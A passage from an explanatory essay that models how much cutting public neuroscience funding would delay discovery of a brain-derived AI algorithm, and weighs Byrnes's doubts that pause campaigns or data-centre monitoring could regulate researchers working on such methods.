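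Cuts also take time to have any effect. MICrONS took nine years, so a project that NIH declines to fund in 2027 might not have reported results until the mid-2030s. If a cut changed nothing for the first five years, there would be a 39% chance that somebody had already found the algorithm by then, which would shrink the six-month delay to about four months.

The routes also share ideas and people, so they are not independent. Less neuroscience could slow the other routes a little, since findings about the brain have encouraged engineers even when they did not determine a design. If halving a also lowered b by 5%, the wait would rise from 11.1 years to 11.6. But neuroscientists who lose their grants can move into AI. If that raised b by 5%, the wait would be 10.6 years. If it raised b by 12.5%, the delay would disappear, and the cut would only have moved the discovery from public laboratories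 to private ones.

Funding cuts would not undo the findings that neuroscientists have already published, and anyone can download the MICrONS data. If Byrnes is right that existing papers will supply most of the details, a large part of an algorithm derived from neuroscience would depend on research that has already been done.

Private money can also replace public money. If donors and investors made up half of the loss in the six-month example, the delay would be about three months. For someone who fears the algorithm, this private funding could be worse than no cut. NIH funds research on many questions and expects the results to be public. A company like Flourish looks for the algorithm itself and may keep its findings secret, so outside safety researchers might not learn of a breakthrough in time to prepare for it.

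Assuming that b stays constant probably exaggerates the delay as well, because new money and better AI tools are both likely to raise b. If b doubled to 0.16, the average wait without any cut would be 5.6 years, and halving public neuroscience funding would add only about two months.

### The routes that would stay open

With the first column's numbers, slowing all the other routes by an eighth, from 0.08 to 0.07, would gain as much time as halving neuroscience. Byrnes does not expect governments to manage even that. He calls regulating researchers who play with toy models "a hell of an ask" and thinks it so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time, even if it were a good idea.

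Byrnes thinks campaigns to pause AI do not reach researchers who are trying to replace language models, because the campaigns are mostly about language models and huge data centres. These researchers can sincerely agree with the campaigners that language models are bad. Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of in this line of work describes it with words that sound like safety, such as "robustness" or "controllability". He expects the researchers, who have already convinced themselves, to convince regulators too. Once the method is known, he thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a dangerous system, and monitoring data centres would help only slightly.

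This pessimism depends heavily on his guess that one gaming chip would be enough. AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Flapping Airplanes would have little need for billions of dollars if they expected to work on home computers. If the algorithm needs a lot of compute, a few companies with large data centres will do much of the search for it, and governments can find and regulate those companies. Slowing them by an eighth would be politically difficult, but it would not take $25 billion away from research on brain diseases.
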